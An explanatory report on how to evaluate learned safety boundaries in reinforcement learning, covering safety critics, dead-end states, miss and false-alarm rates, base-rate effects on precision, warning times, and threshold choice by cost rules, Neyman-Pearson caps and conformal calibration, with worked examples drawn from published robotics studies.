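# Evaluating a learned safety boundary in reinforcement learning: false negatives, precision and accuracy when unsafe states must never be classified as safe

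## What a learned safety boundary is and why its two errors are unequal

A learned safety boundary is a line a trained model draws between situations in which a machine may act freely and those in which something should stop it. Engineers use such boundaries in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Errors are harmless in a video game, but on a physical robot they can break the robot or things near it.

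The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent observes the current state of the environment, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time, usually counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones.

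Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a robot arm in this way to pick up a USB connector and push it into a slot on a motherboard. The state is a pair of camera images plus 19 numbers for the arm's position, speed, grip and contact forces. The policy picks the next movement ten times a second. Pressing too hard or touching a forbidden part of the board counts as a failure. An agent that learned the task without restraints caused an average of 56 unsafe events in a three-hour session, compared with 15 when a learned boundary was used.

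### From a score to a boundary

What the designer usually has to begin with is a yes-or-no signal that something has already gone wrong: the robot has fallen, the object has dropped. That is too late to prevent anything. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, therefore trained a safety critic, a neural network that takes a state and a proposed action and estimates how likely failure is later on. It learns from a recursion:

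Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c(s) is 1 if the state s is already a failure and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and E is an average over possible outcomes. The discount γ, slightly below 1, gives distant failures less weight. A failed state scores 1. If γ is 0.95, an action one step before a certain failure scores 0.95, and one ten steps before it scores about 0.60. Training on many recorded steps carries the failure signal backwards along the paths that led to failure.

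A threshold on the score sets the boundary, and a state and action count as unsafe when their score is at or above the threshold. Because the recursion takes a′ from a policy, the score measures the risk of continuing with that policy, and a different policy would give the same state and action a different score.

The boundary can make two kinds of error. A false negative, or miss, is an unsafe state that the classifier labels safe. A false positive, or false alarm, is a safe state that it labels unsafe. This report uses "positive" to mean "unsafe" throughout, but the literature is inconsistent. Shithil and Liu also count unsafe cases as positive, whereas *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) counts safe ones. Its "false-positive rate" is therefore the share of unsafe steps that its critic classified as safe, which is the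 dangerous error, while its false-negative rate measures needless caution.

### Where the boundary acts

The most direct use of a learned safety boundary is to block actions. Srinivasan and colleagues set the probability of every action that scores above the threshold to zero, and the agent samples from the remaining actions. A component that checks each proposed action and overrides the unsafe ones is called a safety filter, or shield.

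Blocking an action leaves open what the agent should do instead. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses a second policy to choose the replacement. The task policy is trained for reward, without regard to safety. When the critic scores its proposed action above the threshold, a recovery policy, trained only to lower the critic's score, takes over until the danger has passed. The task policy's training data pairs each outcome with the action it proposed, not the one the robot carried out. Otherwise, the task policy would not learn that its proposal led to the interruption, and could keep proposing the same action.

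The boundary can also work through the reward. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), any action that leads to a state labelled irreversible earns slightly less than the worst ordinary reward, so the policy learns to keep away. How large the penalty must be depends on how long disaster takes to arrive. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked it out for an agent that, once it has failed, receives −C at every step for ever. If failure follows within H steps of becoming unavoidable, the best policy stays safe whenever

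C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, a failure ten steps off calls for a C of only about 0.11. A failure a hundred steps off calls for about 1.73.

A penalty changes what the agent learns to prefer, but the agent can still take unsafe actions while it learns. A filter acts on the agent's next movement. If the boundary classifies an unsafe state as safe, a filter therefore lets the unsafe action reach the motors immediately, whereas a penalty scheme first distorts the training and causes harm through the resulting policy.

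### Dead ends and the optimal boundary

A safety boundary must exclude more than the failures themselves, because momentum can make a failure unavoidable before it happens. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary et al., 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. If its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 31 metres to stop, so at that speed every position closer to the curb than that is already unsafe. At 40 km/h, the stopping distance is under 8 metres.

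*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts states into three kinds. In a failure state, the accident has already happened. A dead end is a state that has not yet failed but from which every policy leads to failure. All other states are safe, meaning that some policy can avoid failure from there, even if the state looks dangerous. Other authors call dead ends "irrecoverable" or "doomed to fail".

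Dead ends also occur outside vehicle control. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) applies the idea to patients and points out that decisions continue, with false hope, after the outcome is settled. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) extends it to conversation, with the example of an AI system that should specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user puts the wrong one in the oven. In all these cases, a designer can usually specify what counts as a failure, but identifying where the dead ends begin requires knowing how the system's state changes over time, which is the main reason to learn the boundary from data.

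Zhang and colleagues call a boundary optimal if it marks the failures and the dead ends as unsafe and nothing else. They also showed that a critic can find it, provided that it scores the *safest possible* policy. Take the lowest discounted risk that any policy can achieve from a given state:

- In a failure state it is 1.
- In a safe state it is exactly 0, because some policy never fails from there.
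- In a dead end it is at least γ^(H−1), because failure comes within H steps whatever the agent does.

With γ at 0.95 and H at 10, that last figure is 0.63. No state has a value between 0 and 0.63, so a threshold in that gap separates safe and unsafe states without error. The proof assumes that nothing happens by chance. Where brakes sometimes fail or people step into the road, even the safest policy carries some risk from ordinary states, so some values fall inside the gap.

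*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to prefer the optimal boundary. Its "perfect" filter steps in only when an action would take the agent out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever. The paper proves that an agent trained with such a filter can, in the long run, achieve as much reward as the best policy that never fails. Safety itself therefore doesn't reduce final performance, and any loss comes from misplacing the boundary. The paper's learned approximation did sometimes misplace it. A filter that relied on the critic's score let some violations through, while one that simulated each action forward to check that the vehicle could still stop recorded none.

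### Why an unskilled policy pulls the line inwards

Most critics score the policy being trained, which is bad early in training, rather than the safest possible policy. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a beginner who drives off narrow roads several times, concludes that narrow roads are very dangerous, and avoids them, even though the problem was his driving and not the roads.

Srinivasan and colleagues had also noticed that if the data include a random early policy, even a cautious action looks unsafe, because reckless ones followed it. They therefore trained the critic on the behaviour of a policy that the critic already constrains. Zhang and colleagues went further and used the critic to score the recovery policy, which takes over when the agent is at risk.

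No policy can have a lower risk than the safest one, so an accurate risk score for a less safe policy never underestimates the lowest achievable risk. At the same threshold, using that score can cause false alarms but no additional misses. Misses come from other sources, such as approximation error and regions that the training data barely cover.

The damage can still be large. In PointGoal1, a simulated navigation task, Recovery RL reached an average reward of 1.155 with 408 violations during training, while the version whose critic scores the recovery policy reached 14.079 with 236. The stricter boundary did worse on both measures, presumably because an agent that is constantly pulled back learns little. This did not hold everywhere. On DoggoGoal1, a harder task with a four-legged robot, the rewards were almost equal (6.969 and 7.002) and the new method had more training violations, 706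 against 546. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the boundary, because the two methods differ in how they train the critic and in whether they keep updating it. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe their critic as scoring the task and recovery policies together, which should reduce the bias, though a combination that still behaves badly would bias the critic in the same way.

### What each error costs

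Thananjeyan and colleagues illustrate what a miss can do with a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. Suppose the critic scores a clumsy reach as safe, the filter lets it pass, and the carton tips over. The carton may break and spill milk on the floor, and the robot can't collect more experience until somebody wipes it up and puts a new carton in place.

Missing an unsafe action may only result in spilt milk, but it can also lead to a state where failure is unavoidable. Later correct classifications can't prevent that failure, and even a good controller can only limit the damage. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter for this case, so that a humanoid robot pushed too hard to keep its balance falls away from the person beside it. The most important alarm is therefore the one in the last safe state, while a better action still exists.

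A false alarm does less immediate harm than a miss. The agent turns back from a road it could have driven safely and loses some reward, but nothing breaks. However, false alarms tend to last when the boundary is enforced, because the agent never gathers the trajectories that would correct them, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out in their 2023 paper. A miss that ends in failure leaves a record that the next version of the critic can learn from.

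Designers mostly choose to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains its critic to overestimate the probability of failure. *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions* (2025) penalises misses more heavily during training. As the penalty rises, misses on the 5,792 training samples fall, reaching zero at 6.92 and staying there, while more safe samples are misclassified as unsafe. The controller uses 6.92, the lowest penalty that eliminates the misses. Zero misses on the training samples is only weak evidence about how the boundary classifies other states.

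A safety filter can prevent most violations with little loss of reward. In *FAITH*, the filtered humanoid stayed clear of the protected area in 99.95% of simulated walks, compared with 80.37% without a filter, and kept 97% of the unfiltered reward.

### The classifier that never misses

A classifier that labels every state unsafe has no misses on any test, but it leaves the agent unable to do anything. A safety boundary therefore can't be judged on misses alone, even though they are much worse than false alarms.

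This is a practical hazard too, because training can slide into it. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, studied a critic that answers only 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe) and must satisfy

b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) · min b(s′, a′)

where i(s) is 1 in a failure state and the minimum runs over the actions available next. In words, an action is unsafe if the agent has already failed or if every continuation is unsafe. Now put 1 everywhere. The right-hand side becomes i(s) + (1 − i(s)), which is 1, and the equation holds. A critic that condemns everything is perfectly consistent with itself, and no amount of checking it against its own equation will expose it. Castellano and colleagues found that adding examples already known to be safe helped to keep the training from collapsing into this solution.

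In experiments on a four-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues took a policy trained without any constraint, which had a violation rate of 0.908 in testing, and used the pretrained Recovery RL critic to decide when a recovery policy should take over. Violations fell to zero over 500 episodes, but the recovery policy was in control for 98.7% of all steps, and the average reward dropped from 16.956 to 0.751. With their own critic, the same policy had a violation rate of 0.002 and kept an average reward of 13.285, so judging by violations alone would favor the Recovery RL critic despite its much lower reward.

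A classifier that never labels an unsafe state safe also needs a measure that falls when it labels too many safe states unsafe, such as the share of safe states it labels safe or the reward the agent still earns. Some designers build such a measure into training. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises its filter for every violation and rewards it for leaving a proposed action almost unchanged.

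The share of safe trajectories that a critic passes is also not enough to judge it by. On the USB task, Shithil and Liu's critic correctly passed 86% of the safe trajectories and caught 82% of the unsafe ones. When they added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, it passed 91% of the safe trajectories but caught only 57% of the unsafe ones.

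## Counting the errors: what accuracy, precision and the false-negative rate each show

How a critic does on safe cases and how it does on unsafe ones are separate results, and no single percentage can replace both. To get them, a tester needs a set of cases with reference labels, the safe and unsafe labels that the test takes as true. The tester runs the classifier on every case and sorts the outcomes into four cells:

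| | Called unsafe | Called safe |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | caught (true positive, TP) | miss (false negative, FN) |
| Truly safe | false alarm (false positive, FP) | correctly passed (true negative, TN) |

The usual measures are all ratios of these four counts:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- False-negative rate, or miss rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall
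- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- Precision of the safe label = TN / (TN + FN)
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

These measures differ mainly in what they divide by. Recall, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate each divide by a row total, so they describe how the classifier labels states that are truly unsafe or truly safe. The two precisions each divide by a column total, so they describe how often each label is correct. Accuracy divides by the total for the whole table. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, does not count the safe states that the classifier correctly labelled safe.

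### Two classifiers and ten thousand states

Suppose a test contains 10,000 states, of which 100 are unsafe. Classifier A misses 2 of the unsafe states and raises 400 false alarms. Classifier B misses 20 and raises 20 false alarms. The last column describes a classifier that calls every state safe.

| | A | B | Everything safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, out of 100 | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| False alarms, out of 9,900 | 400 | 20 | 0 |
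| Accuracy | 95.98% | 99.60% | 99.00% |
| Precision | 19.7% | 80.0% | undefined |
| Recall | 98% | 80% | 0% |
| False-negative rate | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.04% | 0.20% | 0% |
| Precision of the safe label | 99.98% | 99.80% | 99.00% |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0 |

B has better accuracy, precision and F1 than A, but it lets through ten times as many unsafe states. A's accuracy is even lower than that of the classifier that never raises an alarm. Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, so A's 380 extra false alarms outweigh its 18 fewer misses. A is the better choice whenever one miss does more harm than about 21 false alarms (380 divided by 18). F1 has the same weakness because its formula also gives false positives and false negatives equal weight.

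A has higher precision for the safe label than B, but the difference is easy to overlook when both figures are above 99%. It is clearer when expressed as errors, since about one in 4,750 of the states that A classifies as safe is unsafe, compared with one in 495 for B.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that predict whether an action proposed by a language-model agent will break a safety rule. The tests used recorded office and household tasks. Most of the recorded actions were harmless and the models classified those correctly, so a model could miss many of the risky cases and still have fairly high accuracy.

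### What changes when unsafe states become rarer

The share of tested states that are truly unsafe is the base rate, 1% in the example. Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate. Then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Now keep A's and B's miss and false-alarm rates fixed and change only π:

| Base rate | Accuracy, A / B | Precision, A / B | Precision of the safe label, A / B |
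|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95.96% / 99.78% | 2.4% / 28.4% | 99.998% / 99.98% |
| 1% | 95.98% / 99.60% | 19.7% / 80.0% | 99.98% / 99.80% |
| 10% | 96.16% / 97.82% | 72.9% / 97.8% | 99.77% / 97.82% |
| 50% | 96.98% / 89.90% | 96.0% / 99.7% | 97.96% / 83.3% |

The classifiers are the same in every row, yet A's precision ranges from 2.4% to 96%. Accuracy changes less, but the ranking reverses, with A scoring higher than B once more than about 18% of the states are unsafe. Filling half the test set with unsafe states is a sensible way to measure misses, but the resulting precision will not match the precision in use.

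The miss rate and the false-alarm rate are the figures to carry from one setting to another, but they hold only if the states within each row stay similar. For example, if the new unsafe states lie closer to the boundary, the classifier will probably miss more of them.

In reinforcement learning the base rate also depends on the agent. *OS-Themis* (2026) makes this point about a critic that judges whether an agent operating a graphical interface has completed its task. "Positive" there means success, so the base rate is the agent's current success rate, and a given false-positive rate lowers precision most when successes are rare, as they are early in training or on hard tasks. With a safety boundary, by contrast, an agent that learns to avoid danger makes unsafe states rarer, so the precision of the alarms falls even if the classifier hasn't changed.

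### The same error under different names

Before comparing published figures, a reader has to check which class each paper treats as positive. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), which tests a defence for language-model agents, and *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) both call a missed risky case a false negative. SMARLA is a monitor that uses a trained agent's estimates of future reward to predict whether the current episode will end in a violation.

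*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses the opposite convention. Its critic predicts whether a walking robot will stay up over the next fraction of a second, and a "false positive" is an unsafe episode that the critic predicted to be safe. *VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) avoids the word "positive" and uses the terms "false-safe" and "false-unsafe" for states, but it also changes the denominator.

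| Source | Name for a miss | Name for a false alarm | Rates divide by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* | false negative | false positive | true class |
| Zolfagharian and colleagues | false negative | false positive | true class |
| *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* | false positive | false negative | true class |
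| Ju and colleagues | false positive | false negative | true class |
| Derajić and colleagues | false-safe | false-unsafe | label given |

Familiar names can also hide a different quantity. In a simulated highway drive, Zolfagharian and colleagues report a recall of 96.6% after ten time steps, although their monitor predicted only 40 of the 59 collisions. They average the recall of the safe and unsafe classes, weighting each by its size:

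(unsafe states / all) · (TP / unsafe states) + (safe states / all) · (TN / safe states) = (TP + TN) / all

When recall is averaged over the classes in proportion to their size, the class sizes cancel and the result equals accuracy. In the paper's test, 941 of the 1,000 drives had no collision, so a monitor that never gave a warning would have had a "recall" of 94.1%. The paper's monitor had a recall of 68% for collisions, which means it missed 32% of them. The paper also gives an unweighted average of F1 over the two classes, 82.1%, which indicates a problem.

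### What FOCAL's critic let through

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* introduces FOCAL, an agent that learns only from recorded data. At each step, FOCAL generates 16 candidate actions, discards those that its critic scores as unsafe, and executes the remaining action with the highest expected reward. If the critic scores all 16 as unsafe, FOCAL takes the one with the lowest hazard score.

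The paper tested the critic on the actions that FOCAL executed. A step counted as unsafe if a violation occurred at that step or later in the episode. The first three measures below come from the paper, restated in this report's terms, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Task | Steps | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision of the safe label | Unsafe steps | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
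| DroneRun | 4,000 | 25.7% | 32.4% | 94.4% | 13.5% | 26% |
| CarCircle | 6,000 | 12.5% | 21.9% | 97.0% | 16% | 44% |
| AntCircle | 9,333 | 22.1% | 31.2% | 89.7% | 26% | 47% |
| AntVelocity | 20,000 | undefined | 9.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SwimmerVelocity | 20,000 | undefined | 20.3% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's "precision" is the share of steps labelled safe that were safe, which was 94.4% on DroneRun. This figure does not measure how often the critic's alarms were right, and about three in four of those were false. The critic's accuracy on that task works out at about 68%, whereas calling every step safe would score 86.5%.

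No violations occurred on the two velocity tasks, so the miss rate is undefined (zero divided by zero). The safe label's 100% precision is no evidence that the critic works, because any classifier that labelled at least one step safe would have achieved it. These runs reflect well on the policy, but they can't show whether the critic can detect unsafe states. A test with only a few unsafe steps would leave much the same doubt.

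The miss rates on the other three tasks also need careful interpretation. When an episode ends in a violation, every earlier step in it counts as "unsafe", including steps from which the agent could still have avoided the violation. Some misses may therefore be steps that the critic correctly judged safe before a later action led to the violation. The paper acknowledges that its figures reflect both the critic and the policy's subsequent actions. The agent also executes an action the critic rejects only when the critic has rejected all the others, so the table doesn't show how the critic would handle unsafe actions in general.

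FOCAL still met the benchmark's safety criterion, a limit on average cost per episode, on all five tasks. On DroneRun, the agent's average cost was 58% of the limit. A policy can meet this criterion even when its critic classifies a quarter of the unsafe steps as safe.

### Dividing by the states called safe

Derajić and colleagues train neural networks to serve as control barrier functions. Such a function is zero or higher in the region it marks as safe, and a filter changes the agent's action just enough to keep the value from falling below zero. They tested the networks on 15 simulated systems, from a pendulum with two state variables to a quadrotor with 13. They ran each system from sampled starting states, using the controls that the network rated safest, and checked whether each run broke a constraint.

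Their false-safe rate is the share of states called safe that turned out to be unsafe, FN / (FN + TN), which is one minus the precision of the safe label. Their false-unsafe rate is FP / (TP + FP), which is one minus the precision of the unsafe label. With their own training method, the average false-safe rate was between 0 and 1.17% on every system, and the false-unsafe rate was between 1.11% and 10.60%.

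A low false-safe rate doesn't guarantee a low miss rate. The false-safe rate was similar for the quadrotor (1.07%) and an underwater vehicle (1.00%), but the quadrotor's boundary classified about 92% of the state space as safe, compared with only about 36% for the vehicle. The miss rates calculated from the published figures are about 12% for the quadrotor and 0.6% for the vehicle. The quadrotor has few unsafe states, so the small fraction of its large safe region that is actually unsafe makes up a sizeable share of them.

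The miss rate is the share of unsafe states that the boundary fails to detect. The false-safe rate is the chance that a state drawn at random from the region the boundary leaves open is unsafe, which matters to someone about to operate there. But an agent doesn't visit states at random, and one that seeks reward near the edge of the region may meet false-safe states much more often than 1% of the time.

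The sampling matters for the same reason. Derajić and colleagues drew about half of their test states from the region called safe and half from outside it. This does not affect their own two rates, but pooling the two halves and calculating a miss rate directly would give about 1.2% for the quadrotor, a tenth of the value for the whole state space.

They add a third measure, the effective safe volume, which is the share of the state space that the boundary classifies as safe, multiplied by one minus the false-safe rate. It helps identify boundaries that classify every state as unsafe, for which the false-safe rate is undefined. One of the comparison methods produced such a boundary in all five training runs on a model of a four-legged robot's trunk. Its false-unsafe rate was nevertheless 0.00%, better than the 3.14% of the working boundary, which classified about 7% of the state space as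 safe.

That perfect score is possible because the network also steers the system during the test. A useless network steers so badly that the system breaks its constraints from every starting state. The reference labels then mark every state as unsafe, so no unsafe prediction counts as an error. For the seven systems with at most four state variables, the authors could avoid this circularity by computing the true safe region on a grid. They divided the overlap between the learned and true regions by their combined area, and their method scored between 93.4% and 99.8%. On the pendulum, a network trained without example data scored 1.5%, although its false-unsafe rate had been 0.00%.

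### Warnings that come too late

The car travelling towards a curb at 80 km/h needs about 31 metres to stop. Suppose a monitor checks it ten times a second, first calls its state unsafe 19 metres from the curb, and labels every later state correctly. It misses 5 of the 14 unsafe states on the way to the curb, a miss rate of 36%. If the tester counts whole episodes and accepts any warning before the crash, the miss rate is zero. But even if the brakes go on as soon as the monitor gives its warning, the car still hits the curb at about 50 km/h, so this episode is a miss for a filter that is supposed to prevent the crash.

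A useful error count therefore needs a minimum warning time, set by how long the safety response takes. A warning that leaves less time than that counts as a false negative, as if there had been no warning.

Ju and colleagues measured warning time alongside the error rates. They used a simulated four-legged robot that received random shoves to compare their critic with SafeFall, a fall predictor that Ziyu Meng and colleagues designed for humanoids. They had trained their critic only on flat ground.

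| | Their critic, flat | SafeFall, flat | Their critic, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Average warning before failure | 0.60 s | 0.24 s | 0.50 s | 0.34 s |

Their critic misses fewer failures and warns earlier, but it raises more than four times as many false alarms. Its miss rate more than doubles on uneven ground. Because SafeFall predicts less far ahead, the authors made the comparison fairer by calculating both error rates from only the last five steps, or a tenth of a second. A prediction could therefore count as correct even if the warning left the robot almost no time to react. The average warning time includes only the failures that a predictor detected, so missed failures don't lower it.

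The accuracy figures in the same comparison are hard to reconcile with the other results. Accuracy is a weighted average of one minus the miss rate and one minus the false-alarm rate, so their critic's accuracy on flat ground should lie between 92.0% and 92.6%, but the paper reports 61.6%. Something must have been counted differently, so the ranking of the two predictors is more trustworthy than the absolute error rates.

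How much warning an agent gets also depends on the task. Zolfagharian and colleagues ran their monitor on three simulated tasks and recorded how many steps remained when it first predicted a violation. In Mountain-Car, where a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, the monitor predicted all 132 violations with an average of 74 steps left and at least 57. In Cart-Pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, it predicted all 99 with at least 67 steps left.

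On the highway, the monitor predicted collisions three steps ahead on average and one step ahead at minimum. The paper points out that 44.6% of the episode still remained on average, but that percentage doesn't show whether a driver has room to brake. If avoiding a collision takes two steps, at least one of the 40 predicted collisions was effectively a miss, in addition to the 19 that the monitor never predicted.

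Waiting for more certainty reduces false alarms but leaves less warning time. The monitor estimates the probability of a violation, with a confidence interval. In Cart-Pole, it raised 11 false alarms when it warned as soon as the top of the interval reached 50%. When it waited until the bottom reached 50%, it raised none, but the shortest warning fell from 67 steps to 8. A table that listed only false alarms and violations caught would omit this loss and make the later warning look better in every respect.

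### What a test report needs

An evaluation should report the four counts first, because a reader can calculate every ratio from them and resolve any doubt about what a ratio's name means. It should also describe how the tester chose the states, including the base rate, and how the tester decided that a state was "unsafe", including which policy acted afterwards and for how many steps. It should specify whether the counts are of states or whole episodes and, since retraining changes the counts, which version of the classifier was tested.

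Every report should state the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately. It should give the precision of the safe label at the base rate expected in use, preferably as odds, and the coverage, which is the share of the state space that the boundary leaves open. For warnings, it should give the minimum and average warning times and the number of failures for which the warning came too late to act on. Accuracy is informative only when compared with the score for calling every state safe, which was 94.1% in the highway test.

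## Setting the threshold so that misses stay rare

Classifiers A and B from the ten-thousand-state example could be the same trained model with two different thresholds. Suppose the model's scores sort the 10,000 states into five groups:

| Group, highest scores first | Unsafe states | Safe states | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 2 | 14 | 86 | 14% |
| 3 | 4 | 294 | 1.3% |
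| 4 | 1 | 599 | 0.17% |
| 5 | 1 | 8,901 | 0.011% |

A threshold just below group 1 gives classifier B, and one just below group 3 gives classifier A. Each possible threshold draws a different boundary:

| Groups flagged as unsafe | Misses | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra unsafe state caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | – |
| 1–2 | 6 | 106 | 6 |
| 1–3 | 2 | 400 | 74 |
| 1–4 | 1 | 999 | 599 |
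| 1–5 | 0 | 9,900 | 8,901 |

Lowering the threshold can only add states to the unsafe side, so it never increases misses or reduces false alarms. If the score is any good, catching each additional unsafe state tends to bring more false alarms, because unsafe states become rarer as scores fall. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

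Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured such a trade-off in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a U-shaped maze with a block somewhere in it. When a filter classifies a push as unsafe, it brakes the ball instead. They gave the same small classifier different inputs. One was the compressed description of the scene that the planner's own model had learned, and another came from a separate image encoder trained only on safe and unsafe labels. The table gives the share of safe actions each filter rejected when its threshold was set for a given miss rate.

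| Target miss rate | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's description | 66.8% | 55.5% | 40.2% | 30.2% | 19.5% | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| Safety-trained description | 28.0% | 24.7% | 20.5% | 16.1% | 11.4% | 7.2% | 4.4% |

The two filters are practically equal at a 20% miss rate, but at 0.2% one blocks two thirds of all safe actions and the other just over a quarter. A comparison at a lenient threshold is therefore little help in choosing a model when misses have to be rare.

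The difference comes from how well each description separates safe cases from unsafe ones. Mootz and colleagues sorted the training data into cells of similar scenes and actions, and counted the safe cases that shared a cell with at least one unsafe case. To catch every unsafe case in the data, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse all of these. They made up 96–97% of the safe cases under the planner's description and 44–46% under the safety-trained one.

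### Putting a price on a miss

If the designer can say how bad each error is, the threshold follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that a state is unsafe. Letting the state pass costs p · c_miss on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) · c_alarm. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p > c_alarm / (c_alarm + c_miss)

Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) give the same rule in *Imbalanced classification*, a review of methods for data in which one class is rare. If a miss counts as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.5, which maximizes accuracy. If a miss counts as much as 999 false alarms, the threshold is 0.001. In the example, this lower threshold flags groups 1 to 4 and results in one miss and 999 false alarms.

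As the penalty for a miss grows, the threshold approaches zero. An infinite penalty means flagging every state with any chance of being unsafe. A learned model rarely outputs a probability of exactly zero, so a designer who takes "never" literally ends up with a classifier that flags nearly every state.

The rule also works only if p is a calibrated probability, meaning that about one in a thousand of the states scored 0.001 are unsafe. A safety critic's score usually isn't calibrated. With the earlier discount of 0.95, a state that is certain to fail in 135 steps scores just under 0.001, so the rule would classify it as safe.

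Feng and colleagues point out that experts often can't supply the costs of misses and false alarms, and that it is sometimes immoral to try. They mention a workaround that sets the cost ratio equal to the ratio of the class sizes. In the example there are 99 safe states for every unsafe one, so a miss would count as much as 99 false alarms and the threshold would be 1%, the same as the base rate. This amounts to minimizing the sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. The workaround is convenient, but it weights a miss by how rare the hazard is, which has nothing to do with how much damage the hazard does.

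### Capping the miss rate

A designer who can't put a number on the harm a miss does may still be able to set a maximum acceptable miss rate. Neyman-Pearson classification looks for the rule with the fewest false alarms that stays within that limit. The idea comes from hypothesis testing, where Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson derived the form of the best test, and *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) applies it to classifiers.

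Every unsafe state that the classifier lets through counts toward the cap on misses, so the designer should let through the states that avoid the most false alarms for each miss they add. That means ranking states by how common they are among safe states relative to how common they are among unsafe ones, and passing them from the top of the list until the cap is reached.

With a 5% cap, the example allows five misses. Passing group 5 uses one and avoids 8,901 false alarms. Passing group 4 uses another and avoids 599 more. Group 3 contains four unsafe states and only three misses remain, so the best rule passes three quarters of that group at random, which leaves about 180 false alarms. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* gives the general form of this rule, including the random choice at the threshold. A designer who doesn't want a safety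 filter to make random decisions can flag all of group 3 and accept 400 false alarms. When scores vary continuously, ties are rare, so the random choice is seldom needed.

This ranking is the same as ranking by p, so the cost rule and the cap both put a threshold on the same score. Any cap therefore implies how many false alarms a miss is worth. In the example, a 5% cap treats one miss as equal to about 74 false alarms, which is the ratio of false alarms to avoided misses in group 3. If that seems far too low for the harm a miss would cause, the cap is too loose.

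The method puts no limit on false alarms. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) illustrates how large the uncapped error can get on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. It proposes letting the classifier return "undecided" and counting errors only among the cases that get a definite answer. This helps a safety filter if the system can do something harmless in undecided cases, such as stop until a person has looked, but a drone in mid-air may not have that option.

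In practice, practitioners don't know the true miss rate at each threshold, only the rate on a sample. Feng and colleagues warn that if a practitioner sets the threshold so that the sample's miss rate equals the cap, the true rate still has a considerable chance of exceeding the cap.

### Ranking a new hazard among known ones

Conformal calibration gets from a cap to a threshold by counting. It needs a finished model and a set of unsafe examples that played no part in building it:

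1. Score each of the n held-out unsafe examples.
2. Compute k = floor(ε(n + 1)), where ε is the miss rate to allow and "floor" means rounding down.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest of the n scores.

Suppose there are 99 examples of unsafe states and ε is 0.05. Then k is floor(0.05 × 100) = 5, and the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If a new unsafe state comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The model misses it only if its score falls below the threshold, in one of the lowest five places. The probability of a miss is therefore 5/100, the 5% that the designer allowed.

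This argument holds even if the model is inaccurate or its scores are not probabilities, but it does require a minimum number of examples. For k to be at least 1, n must be at least 1/ε − 1, which is 19 examples for a 5% miss rate, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With 998 examples and a target of 0.1%, k is zero and the only available threshold flags everything. With exactly 999, the threshold is the lowest score of any known hazard, so a single mislabelled example can lower it to the bottom of the score range.

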